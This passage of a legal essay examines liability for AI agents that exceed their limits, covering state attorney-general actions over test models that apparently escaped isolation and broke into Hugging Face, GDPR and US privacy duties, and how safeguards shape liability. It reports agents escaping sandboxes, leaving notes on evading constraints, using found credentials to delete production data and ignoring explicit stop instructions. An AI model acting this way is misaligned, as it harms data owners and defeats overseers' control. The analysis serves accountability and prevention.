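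On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wrote that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they didn't name a particular statute or an injured consumer.

The letter argues, based mostly on news reports, that OpenAI was "on notice". An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests.

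The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect employees who report problems. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". The letter is a request, which OpenAI can refuse unless a court orders it to comply.

Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to the announcement, the investigation will examine whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

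The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. They cover the July attack, the safety measures around the tests, complaints from staff, and other incidents in which OpenAI's models entered systems without permission. One is for documents showing the harm to "any person", which the subpoena defines to include companies. None covers OpenAI's advertising or what it told customers, which is surprising for an investigation under a deceptive trade practices statute.

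### Who was the consumer?

An obvious difficulty with the states' theory is that it isn't clear whom OpenAI deceived or which consumers it injured. Hugging Face is a business, OpenAI sold it nothing in connection with the attack, and at least one of the models was an unreleased version still being tested.

OpenAI's paying customers are the consumers most likely to count as misled in a **deception** case. The model that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to be for sale for such a claim to work, because OpenAI sells other products, and people may choose them partly because of what it says about safety. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that the FTC investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. But a state would have to find a particular misleading statement and show that it mattered to buyers, which could be difficult if subscribers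 never thought about how OpenAI isolates its hacking tests.

On 14 October a group of state attorneys general brought a more conventional case. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi. The users in that case are easy to identify, but the case is little guide to whether the same laws cover an escaped test model.

A practice can be legally **unfair** even if its victims aren't the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and the Ninth Circuit held the website's operator liable for an unfair practice, although many of the victims had never dealt with it. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal court in Illinois accepted that small businesses and other organisations can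 count as consumers, though a large technology company like Hugging Face fits that category less naturally.

The states' best answer is therefore that the injured consumers are the people who use Hugging Face and the other services the agents entered. They couldn't have avoided the risk, since they had no way to know about the tests. OpenAI tests its models in order to sell them, so the testing is part of its trade. The states could add that a likely injury is enough under the federal standard, and that OpenAI could have isolated the models better and still kept most of the benefits of testing.

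Injury would still be hard to prove. By OpenAI's count, its agents opened only five customer datasets, and Hugging Face itself bore the largest known cost, rebuilding the servers. A state would need to identify people the attack harmed or show that more attacks were likely. The warnings in the letter would help show that more attacks were likely, but every improvement OpenAI has made since July weakens that argument.

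The wording of Alabama's statute is a further obstacle because its general clause bans "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices but doesn't mention unfair ones. The statute also defines a consumer as a natural person who buys goods or services for personal, family or household use. A judge could decide that reckless testing is unconscionable, but that would stretch a word courts normally use for grossly one-sided dealings with a customer.

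Even if a state proved its case, a court might not grant the ban on all advanced hacking tests that the 15 attorneys general want, because it would also stop OpenAI from finding out what its models can do before it sells them. An order requiring a sealed environment, live monitoring and a named person with the duty to stop a test would be easier to justify, because it would remove most of the risk while preserving most of the benefit of testing.

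## Which privacy and data protection duties does an overreaching agent break?

An overreaching AI agent can harm people by reading personal data it doesn't need, sending it to someone, or destroying it. The agent in the cloud-bill example looked through the firm's storage and wiped the records of the client's customers. European law covers all three harms, and its duties apply whether or not anyone meant the agent to act. American law is much stronger where data reaches an outsider than where an agent only reads or deletes it.

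### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes reading, sending and erasing information about an identifiable living person. It applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there. It doesn't cover purely personal activities, so private users don't break it when an agent empties their own inbox, though the company that supplies the agent might.

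Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The UK's regulator is the Information Commission's Office (ICO), formerly the Information Commissioner's Office. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* calls controllers "the main decision makers".

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, explained how these roles apply to agents in its February 2026 guidelines, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes them as the first such detailed guidelines from a European authority. The AEPD starts by asking who would be responsible if the organisation did the same job without AI. If a firm buys an agent as a service and uses it on customers' data, the firm remains the controller and the agent's provider is its processor.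 A provider that also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use.

In the cloud-bill example, the client is the controller because it decided to collect its customers' details. The firm stores them for the client and is a processor, while the developer and the cloud provider work for the firm as sub-processors. Under Article 28, the firm needs the client's authorisation to bring in a sub-processor and may use the data only as the client instructs. The client presumably never told the firm to run an AI agent over customer records to reduce the firm's own bill, so the firm may have broken Article 28 before the agent deleted anything.

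A processor that decides for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use. European regulators are unlikely to accept the defence that the agent, not the firm, decided to use the client's data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report, says that organisations don't fully control how agents behave but do control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate.

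That answer is convincing where the data was already in the firm's care, but less so where an agent breaks into a stranger's system. If the five datasets that OpenAI's agents opened at Hugging Face contained personal data, OpenAI could argue that it never decided to process that data. A regulator could reply that the agents opened the datasets to complete tests OpenAI had set. According to Neely's *AI agents* (2026), the ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about agents that reached outside systems, but had found nobody in breach by 8 October.

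### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can break two GDPR principles without sending or deleting anything. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the organisation to the data it needs for those purposes.

The cloud-bill agent was looking for unused files. It could have checked the files' sizes and when they were last opened, which would have exposed little about any customer. If it opened the files instead, it processed names and addresses for no good reason. The AEPD gives a similar example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person.

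A vague goal such as "cut the cloud bill" makes this worse, because almost any file might help achieve it. The ICO warns organisations against defining purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do, and against giving the agent access to information that might be useful one day. This means giving each agent the narrowest credential that will do the job.

An agent that opens a file unnecessarily may also give a copy to another company, because most agents send what they read to a model on the developer's servers. If no contract makes that company a processor, the organisation may have disclosed the data unlawfully.

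### Destroying data is a security breach too

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the cost and the available technology. Security includes keeping data available as well as secret, and the article expressly mentions the ability to restore access after an incident. A company in PocketOS's position, where one command deleted both the live data and the backups, would struggle to show that its measures were adequate.

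In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate, in a case about hackers who took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court added that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate. A firm that gave its agent a narrow credential and kept a working backup system might therefore have complied with Article 32, even if the agent got round both. The cloud-bill firm probably didn't comply, because it left an administrator's credential in an old file.

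A "personal data breach" is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Accidental deletion by an employee qualifies even if no hacker is involved, and deletion by the employer's software should too.

Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must still record it. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

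Agents make it harder to tell when the 72 hours begin. European regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. If an agent logs a deletion on Friday night and no employee reads the log until Monday, the period probably starts on Monday, because software isn't a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. But the regulator could ask why nobody had set up an alert, since good security includes noticing breaches.

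### Compensation without intent

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress that a breach of the regulation causes them. They don't have to prove that the controller intended the breach or was careless. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

A company can't escape liability simply by showing that someone ignored its instructions. In *GP v juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising after objecting to it, and the company blamed staff who hadn't followed its procedures. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't enough, because a company must make sure that people working under its authority follow its instructions. A company whose agent ignored the instruction "don't delete anything" would have an even weaker excuse, because it chose the software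 and gave it access.

In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the court held that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, although the damage needn't be serious. Sums are often small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for simple loss of control over data. A customer might get nothing if an agent read their data but did nothing more with it.

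The customers could sue the client as controller, and could sue the firm if it had broken a duty that applies to processors or gone beyond the client's instructions. Each company responsible for the damage is liable for the whole sum, and one that pays it can recover the other's share. The client can't use Article 82 for its own $60,000 loss, because the GDPR protects the people the data describes.

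Fines do depend on fault. The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, even if its managers didn't know about it. The maximum fine for breaking the security and notification rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So a regulator might issue an order without a fine after an unforeseeable deletion, but could impose both if the controller had left an administrator's credential exposed.

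### What regulators have told companies that use agents

European regulators agree that existing law applies to agents, but little of what they have published is binding. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's January report is explicitly not "guidance". *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO set out its current reading of the law in a 37-page call for evidence on 8 October 2026. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO would take into account when enforcing the law. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said the same day that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

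The ICO's questions suggest what an investigator might ask for after an incident. They cover whether companies keep agents' sessions separate, give each agent an identity, and keep logs that reveal tampering (Rijo, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

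The AEPD's most concrete suggestion is the "Rule of 2", which it takes from computer security. An agent may do any two of the following without human supervision, but not all three:

- process information from untrusted sources
- reach sensitive data or systems
- take actions automatically.

The rule mainly protects against hijacking. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the cloud-bill deletion, because that agent could have done all the damage using the firm's own trusted files. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum. It separately recommends making some of an agent's actions reversible, which would help much more with an overhelpful agent. In October it advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

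Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, warned that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent may read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement concerns what companies do with the data more than how far an agent overreaches. More general guidance may come from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. Its annual report, EDPB (2026), promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

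### American law on security and breach notification

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a breach notification law, but these laws usually cover only certain sensitive information, such as a name combined with a social security number or medical details. In most states, the duty to notify arises when an unauthorised person acquires the data, though in New York unauthorised access is enough. Deleting data without copying it generally does not trigger a duty to notify.

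California gives businesses 30 days to tell residents about a breach. A company that holds data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. The law exempts data that "an employee or agent" acquires in good faith for the business's own purposes, as long as nobody misuses it or discloses it further. An AI agent isn't a legal agent, but a business could argue that if its software opens a customer file unnecessarily, that is even less of a breach than if an employee had done so.

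California also requires reasonable security against unauthorised "access, destruction, use, modification, or disclosure", so this duty does cover deletion. Other states have similar rules, and the FTC and state attorneys general can treat poor security as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets individuals sue when poor security leads to the theft or disclosure of certain unencrypted data. They can claim between $107 and $799 each per incident without proving financial loss. If an agent emails the bank login details of 2,000 customers to an outside consultant to get advice on storing them more cheaply, the business could owe between $214,000 and about $1.6 million. But the Act doesn't apply to most small businesses, and it gives a company 30 days to fix the problem before customers can claim these sums. The claim also requires "unauthorized access *and*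 exfiltration, theft, or disclosure", so customers have no claim under the Act if an agent only reads or deletes their details.

### Reading other people's messages

Some interception laws let victims claim large fixed sums. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 bans intentionally intercepting a communication, and a victim can claim $10,000 or more. Most courts require the interception to happen while the message is in transit, so an agent reading old emails doesn't count as intercepting them. The Act also usually allows interception if one party to the communication consents.

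Suppose Alice, who lives in California, connects an agent to her phone calls and messages so it can manage her diary. Bob calls her, and the agent listens. Because Alice has consented, Bob is unlikely to have a claim under the Wiretap Act. If she had told the agent to listen only to calls from her dentist, her consent might not cover Bob's call. But Bob would then have to prove that the developer intercepted the call intentionally, and the developer didn't know its agent would ignore her limit.

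The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 is stricter because it requires everyone's consent. Section 631 bars an outsider from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit, and victims can claim $5,000 for each violation. Bob can't use section 631 against Alice merely for listening to her own call, because a party to a conversation can't illegally eavesdrop on it. His claim depends on whether the agent's developer counts as an outsider or just as the supplier of Alice's equipment.

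Federal judges in California disagree about how to decide this. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom used software from a vendor, FullStory, to record what visitors did on its website. The court compared FullStory to a tape recorder and treated it as an extension of Noom, because FullStory did not use the recordings for its own purposes.

*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) concerned Google software that analysed customer service calls to other companies. The judge asked whether Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, regardless of whether it had. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026), contract terms that reserved rights to use the data made that capability plausible, so the claim could continue. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a court reached a similar result for an AI voice assistant, partly because of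 its provider's privacy policy.

Under *Graham*, Bob would probably lose if the developer used his call only to manage Alice's diary. Under *Ambriz*, he could win even then, if the developer was able to train its models on the call. *Graham* fits the purpose of the law better where a vendor acts only as a recording machine. *Ambriz* is easier for callers to use, since they can read a privacy policy but can't see what happens on a company's servers. PYMNTS notes that strict technical and contractual limits on a vendor's use of data may reduce its legal risk but make its products harder to improve. A company that promised Californians what several have now promised the Irish regulator would have a better defence, especially if its systems enforced the promise.

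Wu bases the errand test for computer access partly on *Graham*, but neither the *Graham* test nor the *Ambriz* test depends on whether an agent did more than its user wanted. An agent that listened to every call Alice made would pass both tests if its developer couldn't use the recordings. A sentence in the developer's privacy policy could make an agent fail the *Ambriz* test even if it did only what she asked.

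### Messages in storage

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages that a service is storing, including some that their recipients have already read, although courts disagree about which of these are covered. It bans people from obtaining a message, altering it or blocking someone else's access to it by intentionally accessing the service without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. Deleting stored email could therefore violate the Act.

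A user can authorise access to messages that they sent or received. Alice can let her agent read emails Bob sent her without asking him, but she can't authorise it to search her business partner's mailbox with a password it found in an old file. If the agent searched the mailbox anyway, the partner would face the same difficulty as a plaintiff under the CFAA, because a damages claim requires a "knowing or intentional state of mind" and neither Alice nor the developer knew about the search.

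### Concrete harm

A plaintiff in federal court must also show a concrete injury, even if a statute provides a fixed sum in damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It found that the others had not suffered a concrete injury, because the mistake had stayed in TransUnion's internal files.

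That distinction weakens most federal claims about an agent that read data but didn't disclose it. A claim is stronger if the agent read sensitive correspondence, since courts have long recognised intrusion into private affairs as an injury. But in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no concrete harm in software that recorded a shopper's activity on a pet supplies website. California's state courts don't apply the federal rule, so some plaintiffs will do better there.

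### Who must tell the client's customers?

Suppose the cloud-bill firm and its client are both in Dublin. The agent deletes the data at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The firm finds out at 3 p.m. and tells the client at 5 p.m.

| Who must notify | Whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, as processor | Client | Without undue delay after 3 p.m. on Monday |
| Client, as controller | Data Protection Commission | 5 p.m. on Thursday, unless the loss is unlikely to put customers at risk |
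| Client | Its customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Firm, if its own lost records include personal data | Data Protection Commission | 3 p.m. on Thursday, with the same exception |

The client's deadline runs from 5 p.m. because that is when the client became aware. If the developer or cloud provider had noticed the deletion earlier, its contract should have required it to warn the firm promptly. If the regulator decided that the firm had become a controller by using the client's data to cut its own bill, the firm would also have to report that loss by 3 p.m. on Thursday.

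Whether the client should tell its customers depends on what data it lost. A dental practice that can no longer see its patients' allergies should tell the patients at once, because somebody could get hurt. A shop that lost a mailing list may not even have to tell the regulator. A backup that restored everything by Monday evening would lower the risk in both cases.

In California, the same deletion probably wouldn't oblige anyone to notify the customers, since no unauthorised person acquired their data. The client would have to rely on its contract with the firm to ensure it heard about the loss, and could then decide what to tell the customers.

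## How do a developer's safeguards change the answer?

A safeguard that prevents the harm helps its developer under every law. If harm happens anyway, the same safeguard can help the developer under one law and hurt it under another. Suppose the agent in the cloud-bill example was meant to ask before deleting anything but didn't. The confirmation step is evidence that the developer took care, but also that it knew its agent might delete the wrong files. If the developer advertised that the agent "always asks", the failure could also make that claim deceptive.

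### Trained refusals and written rules

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a computer virus. Refusals do little to restrain an overhelpful agent, because the user usually asks for something harmless, like cutting a cloud bill.

Written rules about how the agent should work are more relevant, but a model can break them, as PocketOS found. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". They are therefore weak evidence of care when a hard limit would have been easy to add.

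Rules can still make a large difference. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym tasks. That tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. In a lawsuit, a developer that had these protections in place could use a result like this to show that it had cut the risk sharply, and a victim could use it to show that a developer's failure to include them mattered.

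A developer that gives its agent a written rule never to run destructive commands also can hardly argue that it didn't foresee the agent running one. But foreseeing a risk is very different from having the intent that the CFAA requires. In a product liability case, a specific rule is useful because an expert can add it to the agent and rerun the task to test whether it would have prevented the damage.

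### Confirmation before irreversible actions

A confirmation step can change who knew about a deletion. In the cloud-bill example, the client has trouble suing the firm under California's computer crime statute or for conversion because nobody at the firm knew about the deletion or intended it. If an employee had read "Delete the client's records?" and clicked yes, that employee would have known and intended it, which would protect the developer and make the firm easier to sue. A message that said only "Optimise 14 resources?" would do much less to protect the developer or expose the firm, because the employee wouldn't have knowingly approved a deletion.

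The confirmation step is useless if the agent can complete it without the user. An agent that can run commands can also type "DELETE" into a box, so Crane wants approval to come through a separate channel, such as a text message.

If an agent has no confirmation step, adding one is the easiest safer design for a plaintiff to propose under the alternative design test. A step that exists but fails can lead to a deception claim, because companies often advertise their safeguards. According to Crane, the documentation for Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS used, described guardrails that "can stop" commands that would alter or destroy live systems. Cursor's lawyers would argue that "can stop" doesn't promise that the guardrails always will. But Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to stop the agent from changing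 anything until the user approves. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A deception claim is much easier to make against a company that keeps advertising a safeguard after learning that it fails, so a court would want to know what Cursor had fixed, and what it was still telling customers, by April 2026.

### Narrow credentials and spending limits

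A narrow credential limits what an agent can do, whatever commands the model generates. If PocketOS's token had only been able to add and remove web domains, Railway's system would have rejected the command to delete the volume. Narrow credentials are therefore strong evidence of care, and they usually cost little. An expert can also describe them precisely as an alternative design, although the company that issues the credential often didn't build the agent.

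Limits on an agent also affect computer access claims. If an agent with a narrow credential uses somebody else's password to get around those limits, its access is plainly unauthorised, but the narrow credential suggests that no person intended that access.

A spending limit that the seller can't see rarely releases the user from an unwanted contract, but it still helps if it blocks the payment.

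### Isolation during tests

A company isolates a model because the model might otherwise reach outside systems. The isolation is therefore good evidence that the company foresaw this risk, which helps a plaintiff suing for negligence. Under the CFAA, the same evidence helps the defendant, because a company that tries to isolate a model doesn't intend it to enter someone else's computer.

How carefully a developer isolated its agents depends on what it left connected. OpenAI had tested its environment but left it linked to a server for installing software packages, and the agents escaped through that server. A plaintiff would ask why OpenAI hadn't copied the packages into the environment beforehand and removed the connection. Anthropic's position is weaker on this point because saying in a prompt that there is no internet access doesn't block access.

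Product liability law rarely matters here because nobody has sold the model under test. Advertising law matters only if the company told customers how it runs its tests.

### Monitoring and logs

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, though an alert reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Failing to switch on a precaution a company already has is hard to defend under the Hand formula.

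An alert also gives the person who reads it knowledge of the problem, so if that person lets the agent continue, the victim can argue recklessness or even intent. A company that doesn't read its alerts can still be negligent.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensible rule will give plaintiffs a standard for judging the company's conduct. Courts generally let jurors consider a company's breach of its own rules, but the breach doesn't automatically prove negligence.

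Logs can help a deployer by showing that it gave careful instructions, or hurt it by showing that it ignored the same error for a month. Alston & Bird advise companies to preserve permissions, prompts, approvals and security alerts, because these may show what the organisation intended and which risks it knew about.

| Safeguard | Negligence | Computer crime laws | Product liability | Consumer protection |
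|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and written rules | Some care, but weak if a hard limit was cheap | A rule shows foresight, not intent | A specific rule is testable; "better training" is not | Risky to advertise as a guarantee |
| Confirmation step | Strong, unless users click through it | The person who approves an act knows about it | The obvious safer design if it is missing | "Always asks" must be true |
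| Narrow credentials and spending limits | Strong and usually cheap | Suggests that nobody intended access beyond the limit | Easy to specify, but often another company's product | An advertised limit must cover every route |
| Isolation during tests | Depends on what stayed connected | Evidence against intent to reach outsiders | Rarely relevant, since nobody sold the model | Relevant if customers heard about it |
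| Monitoring and logs | Strong if someone acts on alerts | An alert that a person read can prove knowledge | Lets an expert replay the failure | Shows whether the advertising was true |

### The safeguard worked and the data is still gone

Suppose the cloud-bill agent holds deleted files for 48 hours so they can be restored. It deletes the client's records at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and an employee notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The hold has expired by then, so the client has lost $60,000 of data even though the safeguard worked as its designer intended.

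The developer has a fair defence in negligence because its precaution would prevent most losses of this kind. The client would answer that weekends are foreseeable and ask what a third day of storage would have cost. If it would have cost a few cents, and many customers check their systems only on working days, 48 hours may have been too short.

In a product liability claim, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the safeguard worked as designed, because the client is challenging the design. The client would propose a 72-hour hold as the safer alternative. The developer would have to explain why it chose 48 hours, and it would be in a much stronger position if it had studied how quickly customers notice deletions than if it had picked the number arbitrarily.

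Hindsight is a danger for any defendant here. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The developer's best defense against this is a record of how often the safeguard succeeded. If customers had recovered files 9,000 times and lost them 12 times, jurors would see that failures were rare, although the same record would prove that the developer knew about the earlier losses.

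### The developer switched the safeguard off

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the safeguards missing from the ExploitGym tests as "intentionally not enabled". A plaintiff would argue that OpenAI was aware of the risk, because nobody switches off a safeguard without knowing what it is for. The hundredfold figure strengthens this argument as an indication of how much protection the models lacked. Cohen and colleagues' recklessness theory rests partly on the decision to leave the safeguards off, although the CFAA still requires intentional access.

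OpenAI replies that it can't test a model's dangerous abilities while a filter blocks every attempt to hack. Such a test would measure the filter, and the company might release the model without knowing what it could do once someone got past the filter. Regulators and customers want that information.

The reply convincingly explains the missing refusals and filters, but not the missing monitoring. A monitor that alerts an engineer to activity outside the test doesn't stop the model from showing what it can do inside the test. OpenAI has in effect accepted this, since it now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all tests where they can use tools. The plaintiff's best argument is therefore that OpenAI could have left some safeguards on without distorting the test results.

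Both of OpenAI's seemingly helpful findings have a weakness as evidence. OpenAI designed the test behind the hundredfold figure after the attack, so the figure shows what the company could have learned beforehand, not what it knew. The claim about the extra day's warning applies to OpenAI's August monitoring system, which the company had improved with hindsight during the investigation. The version available in early July might have missed more, so an expert would want to run that version on the original logs.

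### The rules forbade the deletion and the credential allowed it

At PocketOS, written rules were supposed to prevent destructive commands, but the token permitted them. Brinsa suggests asking who created the condition that led to the harm, who could reasonably have prevented it, and what each of the four companies involved knew and told its customers.

The facts are most awkward for **Railway**, the cloud provider. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion sent as a direct command from software took effect immediately. The agent sent its command through a route that Abdelwahab calls legacy. Railway had therefore already built the safeguard but left it off the route that software was most likely to use. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway would answer that it received a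 valid token and that tokens with narrower permissions were available.

**Cursor** built the application and could have required approval before the agent sent commands to outside services. Its advertising may also expose it to a deception claim. In its defence, it couldn't know that a token for managing web domains could also be used to delete databases, and PocketOS may have chosen settings that let the agent run commands without approval.

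PocketOS left the token in a file the agent could read, and its latest usable backup outside Railway's volume was three months old. Railway warned in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS can argue that it bought the most capable model available, wrote explicit safety rules and relied on what its suppliers told it.

Anthropic trained the model that looked for another credential when the first one failed. The model's tendency to do this contributed to the loss, but Anthropic didn't know about the token, the file or the lack of an undo option.

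A jury in a negligence case would probably blame Anthropic least, because the other three could each have made the deletion impossible or reversible, while Anthropic could only have made it less likely. Their shares of the blame are harder to predict. Railway's looks largest if jurors focus on the nine seconds in which the data disappeared, and PocketOS's grows if they ask why it kept no recent copy elsewhere.

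Contracts could override much of this, because PocketOS's suppliers probably cap what they owe it, whatever share of fault a jury would assign them. The law firm Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises business customers to negotiate contracts that require approval steps and access controls. It adds that a supplier shouldn't be able to market an agent as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for the agent's unauthorized actions.

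### What risk records prove

A record showing that a company weighed a risk and acted on it is useful evidence against a claim of recklessness. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about guardrails before making it. If a test needs reduced safeguards, the record should contain the risk assessment, the containment measures, and who approved it. They think such an analysis can be an effective defence.

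The same document can also prove that the developer knew about a risk. Suppose an engineer writes, "The package server could give the model a way out." If the next entry shows that the team removed the server, the record is close to a complete answer to a claim of recklessness. If instead a manager replies that removing it would delay the test by two weeks and approves the run, the record may be the plaintiff's best exhibit.

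Keeping no records is not much safer. A company without records can't show that it considered the risk, and its employees can still testify about what they discussed. Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, expect that some disputes over agents may depend partly on the steps a developer documented. Companies can often keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but they generally can't show a jury the favourable parts and withhold the rest.

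A court reading these records would also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. One OpenAI team knew about the early warning in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July didn't understand the warning's significance. That would help OpenAI little in a negligence case, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and poor communication is itself a kind of carelessness. It matters more for recklessness, because courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can combine what several employees knew when no single person understood the danger.

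### System cards as notice

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what went wrong. If a card describes a model that works around obstacles by forbidden means, the developer can't later say that such behaviour was unforeseeable. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's August report, with its hundredfold figure, have the same effect. A developer that now runs a similar test without the production protections can't claim not to know how much they can matter.

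A developer's notice of a tendency in one model is weaker evidence in a case about another. Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview in the same month as the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS was using Claude Opus 4.6. A plaintiff would need to show that the two models shared the tendency, or that Anthropic had also seen it in Opus 4.6.

A card also puts customers on notice. A bank with its own AI team would struggle to claim it didn't know an agent might overreach when the developer had published a chapter about it. The cloud-bill firm has a better excuse, because few small businesses read a long technical document before buying a $200 subscription. For such businesses, a card is a poor substitute for a warning on the screen where they connect the agent to their storage.

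Developers might respond by publishing less, but state law increasingly limits that choice. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 7 July 2026, follows the transparency laws of California and New York and adds audits by outside firms from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, but an auditor's warning that a company ignored would be powerful evidence in a private lawsuit.

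### Can a victim point to the developer's later fixes?

Safeguards that a developer adds after an accident generally can't be used to prove fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of later measures that would have made the accident less likely, if it is offered to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. So Hugging Face couldn't prove negligence by showing that OpenAI now monitors its tests, and PocketOS couldn't prove it by showing that Railway now lets customers undo every deletion.

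The rule has several gaps that matter in these cases.

- **Earlier measures.** It covers only what a company did after the harm. Railway's website already had a 48-hour undo when the agent deleted the database, so PocketOS could rely on that. OpenAI rebuilt its package server just before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so a plaintiff could use that repair to show that the company knew something was wrong and fixed only part of it.
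- **Other purposes.** North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), a state rule that follows the federal one, lets a court admit a later fix to contradict a witness, or to prove control or feasibility if the defendant disputes them. If OpenAI argued that monitoring tests was impractical, Hugging Face could show that OpenAI now does it.
- **Other companies' fixes.** In *Ponds v. Force Corporation*, a federal court in Louisiana cited decisions that admit repairs by someone who isn't a defendant. If PocketOS sued only Cursor, the rule might not keep out Railway's new undo. Cursor would probably want the jury to hear about it, since it suggests that Railway was to blame.

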